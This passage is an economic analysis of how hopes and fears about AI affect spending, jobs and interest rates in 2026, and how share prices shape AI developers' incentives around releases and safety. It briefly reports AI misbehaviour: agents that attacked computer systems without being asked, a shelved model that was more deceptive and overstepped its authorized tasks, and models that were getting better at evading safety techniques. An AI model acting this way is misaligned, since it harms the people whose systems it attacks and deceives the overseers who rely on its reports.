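Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier found evidence for this mechanism in *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations* (2006). Using postwar US data, they isolated changes in share prices that were unrelated to productivity at the time and, separately, the changes that best explained long-run productivity. The two were almost identical, which suggests that investors had learned about future technology before companies were using it. After such news, consumption, investment and hours worked all rose a few years before productivity did. They estimated that such news explained about half of the fluctuations in the US economy.

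Robert Barsky and Eric Sims disputed that estimate in *News Shocks and Business Cycles* (2011). Using a different statistical method, they found that good news raised consumption but at first lowered hours worked, investment and output. That also makes sense in theory, since people who expect to be richer have less reason to work hard now. The AI boom looks more like Beaudry and Portier's result, because investment has risen.

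Good news can also cause a recession if it turns out to be wrong. In *An Exploration into Pigou's Theory of Cycles* (2004), Beaudry and Portier modeled an economy in which companies build too much because they overestimate future demand. When they realize their mistake, they stop building, and output falls even though no technology has been lost. The telecom bust was more like this than like a panic.

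Guido Lorenzoni explained how such mistakes could spread in *A Theory of Demand Shocks* (2009). In his model, people know how productive their own business is but have only a noisy public signal about everyone else. Suppose people see a signal that AI will raise incomes by 20%, treat half of that as noise, and spend as if they will gain 10%. If the true gain is zero, their extra spending raises output, jobs and inflation for a while, and then all three return to where they would have been. An overly gloomy signal has the opposite effect, so a widely read essay could cause a small slump if enough people took it as information about their own future.

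Economists at the Bank for International Settlements applied similar reasoning to AI in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). In their model, AI lowers inflation at first because goods become cheaper to make, unless households and companies expect the productivity gains, in which case inflation rises immediately. But the model treats AI as a productivity gain, so it captures people's hopes for AI better than their fears.

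### What shareholders spend

Higher share prices also raise spending by making shareholders richer. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated this wealth effect in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) by comparing US counties whose residents own many shares with counties whose residents own few. When the market rose, the counties with more share wealth gained more jobs and pay in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in industries that sell mainly to other places. From this, they inferred that people spend about 3.2 cents more per year for each extra dollar of share wealth.

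By the same estimate, if the autumn sell-off had cost US households $5 trillion by November 20, when the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its early October level, a lasting loss of that size would reduce their spending by about $160 billion a year. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.5 trillion. The cut in spending would equal about 0.5% of that. By December 1 the index was 5.3% below its record, which would reduce the effect to about 0.2% of GDP.

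The essay's 38% crash would do much more damage. If losses grow in proportion, households would lose about $16 trillion and cut their spending by about $520 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP. Businesses would lose those sales and lay off workers, who would then spend less. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors calculated that a 20% change in share prices changes total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years if the central bank doesn't respond. A lasting 38% fall would then cut hours by about 1.3%, roughly the work of two million people.

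That is enough for a mild recession, but it falls far short of the essay's 10.2% unemployment, which would mean about ten million more people out of work than in late 2026. The essay's scenario requires AI to replace workers on a large scale, or a credit crisis much worse than anything in 2026, because losses on shares alone would not raise unemployment that much.

### Workers who save because they are afraid

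People who fear losing their jobs usually save more, which economists call precautionary saving. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 this year, expects the same next year and earns no interest on savings. If next year's income is certain, the worker has no reason to save. But suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes the job and next year's income drops to $25,000, the same 75% fall as the product manager's.

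If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, as in the earlier interest rate example with γ equal to 1, the worker saves an amount s (in thousands of dollars) that satisfies:

1/(100 − s) = 0.9/(100 + s) + 0.1/(25 + s)

The left side is the value of a dollar spent now, and the right side is its average value next year. Solving for savings gives about $9,700. A worker certain to earn the same average income next year, $92,500, would save only $3,750. Uncertainty accounts for the other $6,000 or so.

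Ten such workers would together spend $97,000 less this year while they all still had jobs. If one then lost their job, that person's income would fall by $75,000. Fear would therefore reduce spending in the first year by more than the layoff later reduces income. Some of the spending would only be delayed, because the nine who kept their jobs could spend their savings afterwards. The example also exaggerates the effect because it covers only two years and leaves out unemployment benefits and existing savings.

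*Job Uncertainty and Deep Recessions* (2017), by Morten Ravn and Vincent Sterk, examines how fear of unemployment can reinforce itself. When worried workers spend less, companies sell less and hire fewer people, which makes jobs harder to find and partly justifies the worry. In the model in Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri's *Wealth and Volatility* (2018), this fear can cause a slump by itself when households have little wealth. When they have enough, a central bank can keep the economy at full employment by cutting interest rates aggressively. A large fall in share and home prices could therefore be dangerous partly because it makes people more sensitive to later fears.

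AI can make the same person richer and more afraid of losing income. Suppose a software manager earns $180,000 and owns $500,000 of shares, which rise 20% on good news about AI. If each dollar of gain adds 3.2 cents a year to the manager's spending, the $100,000 gain adds $3,200 a year. The 10% chance of losing three-quarters of their income, from the example above, would cut their spending by about $17,500.

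Good news about AI could lower total demand, but only if a large minority of workers were worried enough to spend less. A $5 trillion rise in household share wealth adds about $160 billion a year to spending. To cancel that out, 32 million workers, about a fifth of US employees, would each have to spend $5,000 less a year.

Extra saving does not always reduce demand. In Caleb Maresca's 2025 model, people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. If their saving pays for data centers, spending moves from restaurants to construction sites, and total spending does not fall.

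### What was visible in 2026

Optimism about AI had a much clearer effect on the US economy in 2026 than fear did. If the five largest technology companies doubled their 2025 capital investment of $380 billion, as forecasters expected, the increase would be about 1.2% of GDP. It would add less than that to US output, because some of the money pays for chips made abroad, but probably still more than the extra consumer spending from a $5 trillion rise in share prices.

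Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, warned throughout the autumn that this boom could overheat the economy. 中财网's *芝加哥联储主席警示：AI投资过热易推高通胀 消费者支出是经济关键* (2026) reports that he said in September that data centers were taking construction workers and equipment away from other projects. He added that if productivity gains arrived later than people expected, the expectation of them might first raise asset prices and investment, much as it does in the news models.

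By October, Goolsbee thought price rises were spreading to parts of the economy unrelated to AI (Hoffman and Goswami 2026, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed’s Goolsbee says*). A shortage of a part or material usually ends once suppliers catch up, but he said in the same interview that nobody expects excess demand to go away by itself (信報財經新聞, *芝加哥聯儲行長:AI溢出效應致需求過熱 難自行消退*).

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Goolsbee said that the building of data centers and "consumers spending out of future wealth" could "easily overheat the economy" (Schneider (2026), in *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge*). He said that people who receive a trillion dollars of wealth will spend it. By the estimate from US counties, they would spend about $32 billion of it a year, or 0.1% of GDP. The total value of shares would have to rise by many trillions of dollars for this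 spending to matter as much as the data centers.

Consumers were spending, though probably not mainly because of AI. 中财网 reported that Goolsbee gave broad consumer spending more credit than data centers for the economy's recent stability. People also kept buying while telling pollsters that the economy was bad, a puzzle he discussed in *Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee on Vibes vs Data* (Scanlon, 2026). Gloomy survey answers are therefore weak evidence that people are saving as a precaution. A rise in saving among office workers, compared with people whose jobs are less exposed to AI, would be much better evidence.

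AI was only one cause of the inflation that Goolsbee called "disturbingly high" (CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026)). Tariffs and the war with Iran also raised prices. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, agreed that AI construction was adding to inflation (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026)), but nobody has convincingly measured how much.

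Part of Citrini's timeline can already be checked:

| | In the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 peak, October 2026 | Almost 8,000 | About 7,800 |
| ServiceNow shares after third-quarter results | Down 18% | Down 27% |
| US job openings, October 2026 | Under 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over the next four months | 5.01% on December 4 |

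Citrini's essay was close on share prices but wrong about jobs and interest rates. Its forecast of the market's peak was close partly by luck, because the fall that followed had almost the opposite cause. In the essay, investors sell because AI's success ruins consumers, while chipmakers keep posting record revenue. Investors actually sold shares in AI builders first, because they doubted that AI would earn enough.

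Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports 7.7 million job openings, the highest since May 2024. New claims for unemployment benefits were low, at 203,000 in the week ending November 14. In the essay, claims reach 487,000, but only in the third quarter of 2027. Most of the defaults and job losses it describes also come in 2027 or later, so the 2026 figures are evidence against only the early part of its story.

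### What one weak month can show

The December 4 jobs report showed a net loss of 6,000 jobs in November, against an expected gain of 90,000, and cut earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But it also showed the unemployment rate falling to 4.0%.

The number of jobs and the unemployment rate can fall together when fewer people want work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. The economist Carl Weinberg called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because, he argued, employers had almost nobody left to hire. But some people may have stopped looking because they couldn't find work, which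 would make the low unemployment rate misleading.

The jobs figure is also too noisy to settle much. It comes from a survey of employers whose usual margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs in either direction, which is larger than the 96,000 gap between the forecast and the first estimate. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March. Neither change turned out to be a trend. The survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of each month, so February's loss came before Citrini's essay and March's gain came after it.

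The breakdown by industry gives little evidence that AI caused November's weakness. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. These aren't the office jobs that the essay predicts AI will replace first. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000.

If frightened office workers were saving more, however, we would expect losses at restaurants and hotels. People also cut back on both when their pay buys less. Hourly wages had risen 3% in a year while prices had risen 3.7%, so the average worker's hourly pay bought about 0.7% less. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. That explanation is simpler than fear of AI and fits the affected industries just as well.

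Several more weak months, together with rising claims for benefits, would be much harder to dismiss. There were a few other warning signs in November. A measure of manufacturing around Philadelphia fell from 20.9 to 6.3, and an index used to predict turns in the economy had declined in October. But a national manufacturing index rose to 55.4, its eleventh straight month above the level that separates growth from decline.

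### The Federal Reserve's dilemma

The Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times in 2025. In September 2026 it raised them for the first time in three years, by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Minutes of its October meeting showed that almost all officials thought another increase would probably be appropriate in December. Traders still expected an increase at the December 8 and 9 meeting after the weak jobs report.

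If the boom comes from expectations of AI, the case for raising rates is strong. People are trying to spend and invest income that the economy can't yet produce, and higher rates would lead some of them to wait. Unchanged rates would also restrain borrowing less than before, because a company that has become more optimistic about its profits is more willing to borrow at 4%. If officials wait for AI to raise productivity and lower prices, people may get used to inflation and demand higher wages. In early December, consumers expected prices to rise 3.5% over the next year, down from 3.7% a month earlier, Newsday reported. The drop gave officials a little more time, but 3.5% is still well above their 2% target.

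But higher rates would also push down AI builders' shares and raise borrowing costs, both for those builders and for software companies that need to refinance. If investors were already losing faith in AI, a rate rise could turn a slowdown in data center construction into a slump. Rate changes take a year or more to have their full effect, so officials have to guess what investors will believe about AI in late 2027.

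Bond markets usually soften the effects of a stock sell-off, because investors who sell shares buy government bonds, which lowers long-term interest rates and makes mortgages cheaper. In November this hardly happened. Ten-year yields stayed near 5% and mortgage rates above 7.3%, according to *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* (Brady, 2026). On a 30-year mortgage of $400,000, a drop from 7.3% to 6.3% would have saved a buyer about $270 a month. Brady also reports that US trading partners bought 60% fewer government bonds in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, which may partly explain the high yields.

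The Federal Reserve has more room to cut rates than it did after the 2008 crisis, when its main rate was already close to zero. By Heathcote and Perri's reasoning, that makes a slump caused purely by fear easier to prevent. But inflation may stop officials from cutting. If AI shares crashed while prices were still rising at 3.7% a year, lower rates would support jobs but risk making inflation worse, while keeping rates high would restrain inflation but put jobs at risk.

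## September to December 2026: what market prices do to the incentives of AI developers

An AI developer that needs investors' money has a reason to care what they expect, which could affect how fast it releases models and how much it spends on safety. In September 2026 the heads of three AI companies called for slower progress, and shares in many AI builders fell on the next trading day.

### The slump of September 14

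On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of agents at OpenAI had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, with training continuing throughout.

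OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, backed the plan, as Sunil (2026) reported in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*. President Trump rejected it. On Monday, share prices moved as follows:

| Company | Role in AI | Change | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | −3.3% | At the close |
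| AMD | Chips | −4% | At the close |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −6% | Over the day |
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10% to −13%, depending on the source | Over the day |
| Amazon | Buys chips, rents out computing | −1.6% | In the morning |
| Meta | Buys chips | +1.4% | In the morning |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, rents out computing | +1.6% | In the morning |
| Alphabet | Buys chips, rents out computing | Almost +2% | In the morning |

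The closing prices come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and the morning prices from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Scott's *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (2026) reported that chip shares as a group lost 5.9% in one session. The wider market fell only slightly. The Nasdaq lost 147 points, or about 0.5%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

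Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt chip sellers more than buyers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centers and keep collecting revenue from the ones they have, but Nvidia would lose sales. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought spending was safe because Meta and other developers would use the extra time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

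Oil also rose above $108 a barrel that day, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. But this bad news would explain a general fall better than a day when chipmakers fell and some of their biggest customers rose. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no company had announced a halt to training. Nvidia's record high on October 6 suggests that investors soon stopped worrying about a slowdown.

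In September Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Suppose a company hopes to raise $50 billion by selling 5% of itself at a value of $1 trillion. If its call for a slowdown lowers that value by 5%, it raises $2.5 billion less. That loss is significant but bearable, and the company avoids it if prices recover before the sale. In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, according to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026). The call for a slowdown evidently did not ruin the offering, though nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched without it.

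### How a high share price makes a data center cheaper

Suppose a developer has 1 billion shares and needs $20 billion for a data center. At $200 a share, it sells 100 million new shares, and its existing owners keep 91% of the company. At $100, it has to sell 200 million, and those owners keep only 83%.

The price can also change whether the data center is worth building. Suppose the managers know that the company is really worth $150 billion without it, or $150 a share, whatever investors are paying:

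| Share price | New shares sold | True value of the data center | True value per share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100 million | $18 billion | $152.73 |
| $150 | 133 million | $18 billion | $148.24 |
| $100 | 200 million | $22 billion | $143.33 |

At $200, the existing owners gain even though the data center is worth $2 billion less than it costs, because the new investors overpay for their shares. At $100, the existing owners lose by building one worth $2 billion more than it costs.

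An inflated price doesn't force a company to waste money. In the first case, the owners would gain even more if the company sold the shares and kept the cash, which would make each share worth $154.55. But investors who pay $200 a share probably expect growth, and a company that leaves their money in the bank will disappoint them.

A lower required return has a similar effect. If a data center costs $20 billion and earns $4 billion a year for seven years, those earnings are worth $20.1 billion today at a required return of 9% but only $18.3 billion at 12%.

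### What managers learn from the price, and what they are paid

Most share trading is between investors, so the company receives none of the money. Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein reviewed how such trading can still affect a company's decisions in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012). Managers may learn from the share price, or their pay may depend on it.

Investors collectively know things that managers don't, such as how much customers plan to spend, so a chipmaker whose shares fall may reasonably build less. However, Bond and his co-authors point out that a price can predict a company's value accurately without helping anyone run it. If a developer announces that its new model failed a safety test and its shares fall, the managers learn nothing about the model from the fall, because investors got the information from them. Developers usually know far more than outsiders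 about whether their models are safe, so they can learn little about safety from share prices.

Managers who learn from prices can also be misled by them. In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008), Goldstein and Alexander Guembel showed how a trader with no information could profit from this. Suppose a company will be worth $110 a share if it carries out a good project and $100 if it doesn't. The trader borrows shares and sells them at an average of $107. Managers see the price falling, conclude that investors know something bad about the project, and cancel it. The shares are now worth $100, so the trader buys them back and makes $7 on each.

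A trader can't profit in the same way by buying shares. If the trader buys at $112 and the encouraged managers expand too far, the company might end up worth $105, and the trader loses $7. In theory, therefore, manipulation will tend to stop good projects rather than start bad ones. Manipulation matters less for a developer whose managers trust their own judgment over the market's, and there is no good evidence that short sellers have stopped an AI project this way.

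Managers and employees who are paid in shares have a more direct reason to care about the share price. A researcher with $3 million of company shares loses $150,000 if delaying a model lowers the price by 5%. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety research is easy to cut because doing so doesn't reduce the current quarter's sales. This pressure is well documented, but the survey is old and covers ordinary companies, so whether AI developers behave this way is conjecture.

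### Racing to justify a valuation

A week after Amodei's essay, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before the IPO, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and it already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense company Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some potential investors were rethinking Anthropic's lead.

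Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, and the company was projecting $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about three times as much. Rising interest rates had made investors more concerned about when profits would come, so the company was discussing how to balance new models against profitability.

This is good evidence that managers considered investors' opinions when they discussed a release. It isn't evidence that Anthropic rushed one, since, according to the same report, the company evaluated the model's safety as part of the decision. Even a developer that never planned to sell shares would want to win customers back from a rival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a race "to win market share and attract investor cash", but the two motives are hard to separate. Researchers could start by checking whether developers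 test their models for less time in the months before selling shares.

### Spending promises that require growth

Anthropic published its IPO filing, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26. An updated filing a week later disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so the commitments equaled about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

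If the payments are spread evenly over ten years, they come to $89.5 billion a year. To keep them to no more than 60% of its revenue, Anthropic would need about $149 billion of revenue a year, more than twice the current rate. If slower releases held revenue to $120 billion, the payments would take up 75% of it. The projected 2028 revenue would cover them comfortably, but they would be a heavy burden if growth stopped.

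Luria predicted that the big cloud companies would rely on their existing data centers in a slowdown. Doing so would help Anthropic less than Microsoft, because Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its computing whether or not it needs it, unless its contracts let it cancel or resell some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand, which would cover about a year and a half of the payments in this example.

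By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. Amodei wrote in his September essay that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". He could believe both statements, but investors who bought shares because of the first will be unhappy if Anthropic acts on the second.

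Anthropic's commitments are documented, but it is only a reasonable conjecture that they will lead the company to take more risks. A public share price can't have caused the commitments, because Anthropic made them before its shares were listed, although it may already have been thinking of the investors it hoped to attract.

### Announcements that move other companies' shares

Developers learned from the software sell-off that a product launch can take billions of dollars off other companies' value. A steep fall in a rival's share price gives the developer free advertising and makes it harder for the rival to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Developers therefore have a reason to time their announcements for effect, or to exaggerate.

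Executives in other industries do time their news. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans et al., 2018) found that chief executives released 20% more discretionary news in months when they were likely to sell shares, and that the extra news was good news. The fall in freight brokers' shares after Algorhythm's claims suggests that investors sometimes sell before checking whether a claim is exaggerated. Any suggestion that an AI developer has deliberately exploited this is conjecture.

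Some critics were suspicious of the call for a slowdown too. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all developers slowed equally, the leader would stay ahead. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Refusing to slow down alone fits that suspicion, but it also fits a sincere belief that doing so would achieve nothing.

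### Trading before a release

Anyone who shorted $1 million of Thomson Reuters stock before the Cowork plugins came out would have gained about $150,000 on February 3 alone. Employees, contractors and early testers often know about a release in advance.

US courts have begun to treat this kind of trade as illegal. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, who worked for the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading because he bought options on a different company, Incyte, after learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. By the same reasoning, an AI company's employee could break the law by betting against a software company before a launch. The February falls show that advance knowledge was valuable, but not that anyone traded on it.

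### Incumbents that want to look ready for AI

Incumbents can try to please investors by claiming to use AI. A similar tactic worked during the internet boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that companies adopting internet-related names earned an abnormal return of 74% over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business they did online. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, although these were aimed at clients rather than shareholders.

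Cutting staff is a less reliable way to raise a share price. Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock studied more than 4,000 job-cut announcements by large US companies between 1970 and 1999. Investors typically reacted negatively in the early years, but less so in later decades. A company might still blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than weak sales. If AI really replaced the workers, the company should be able to maintain its output without rehiring.

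### When prices encourage caution

Investors don't always reward speed. Microsoft's shares fell 10% on January 29, their worst day since March 2020, after it reported record AI spending and slower cloud growth, according to Semafor's *Tech stocks fall on AI spending jitters* (2026). Shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose on the morning of September 14, which suggests that shareholders liked the idea of these companies spending less.

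So far, market prices seem to have had little effect on how AI developers behave. Forecasters still expected the five largest technology companies to double their capital spending in 2026. These companies could pay for much of it from their own profits, so lower share prices did little to stop them. Lower prices should do more to restrain developers that depend on outside money, though those developers may respond by releasing products sooner to bring in revenue.

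Going public also forces a company to describe its risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to them. Anthropic warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

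However, the length of a risk disclosure is a poor measure of its candor. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risks in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, but also 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger of extinction. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing included little about risks to people other than investors.

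Share prices also leave out harm to people other than the shareholders. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a $900 billion company an extra $5 billion, but adds a 0.2% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of harm to other people. The owners' expected loss is $1.8 billion, so they gain from the early release even though the expected harm to others is $20 billion.

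Investors sometimes punish companies for faulty products. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that when drugs and cars were recalled, shareholders lost more than the direct cost of the recall, though a later study disputed the result for cars. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. That loss would encourage more testing if investors were reacting to the error itself, but more haste if they feared that Google was falling behind.

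### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

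OpenAI gave up a product launch while competing fiercely for business customers, so commercial pressure doesn't always determine what developers do. But OpenAI had no public share price to protect. On September 12, Altman had ruled out a 2026 IPO, saying that safety concerns made it a bad time. Giving up the launch may also have been good business, since a deceptive model could have driven customers away.

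OpenAI's cautious decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, when it was due, may have reduced its revenue. In December, AI shares fell on news that the company was behind its fourth-quarter revenue targets. The link between the two is conjecture, but it illustrates how investors can penalize a careful decision without knowing it, because they see the missing revenue but not any accident the decision prevented.

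### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders tried to protect the company from this kind of pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic shares directly, elects most of the board. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. That control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so if a founder's $10 billion stake fell by 10%, only about $200 million of the $1 billion loss would be money they had planned to keep.

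Public shareholders therefore can't remove the managers for delaying a model. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (Olson, 2026) criticized the company for taking investors' money while giving them so little influence. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this structure. Any such discount was too small to stop the IPO price from exceeding its original range.

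But shareholders who can't vote can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its commitments and to keep employees whose pay depends on the shares. The structure also does nothing to stop the founders from racing. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.
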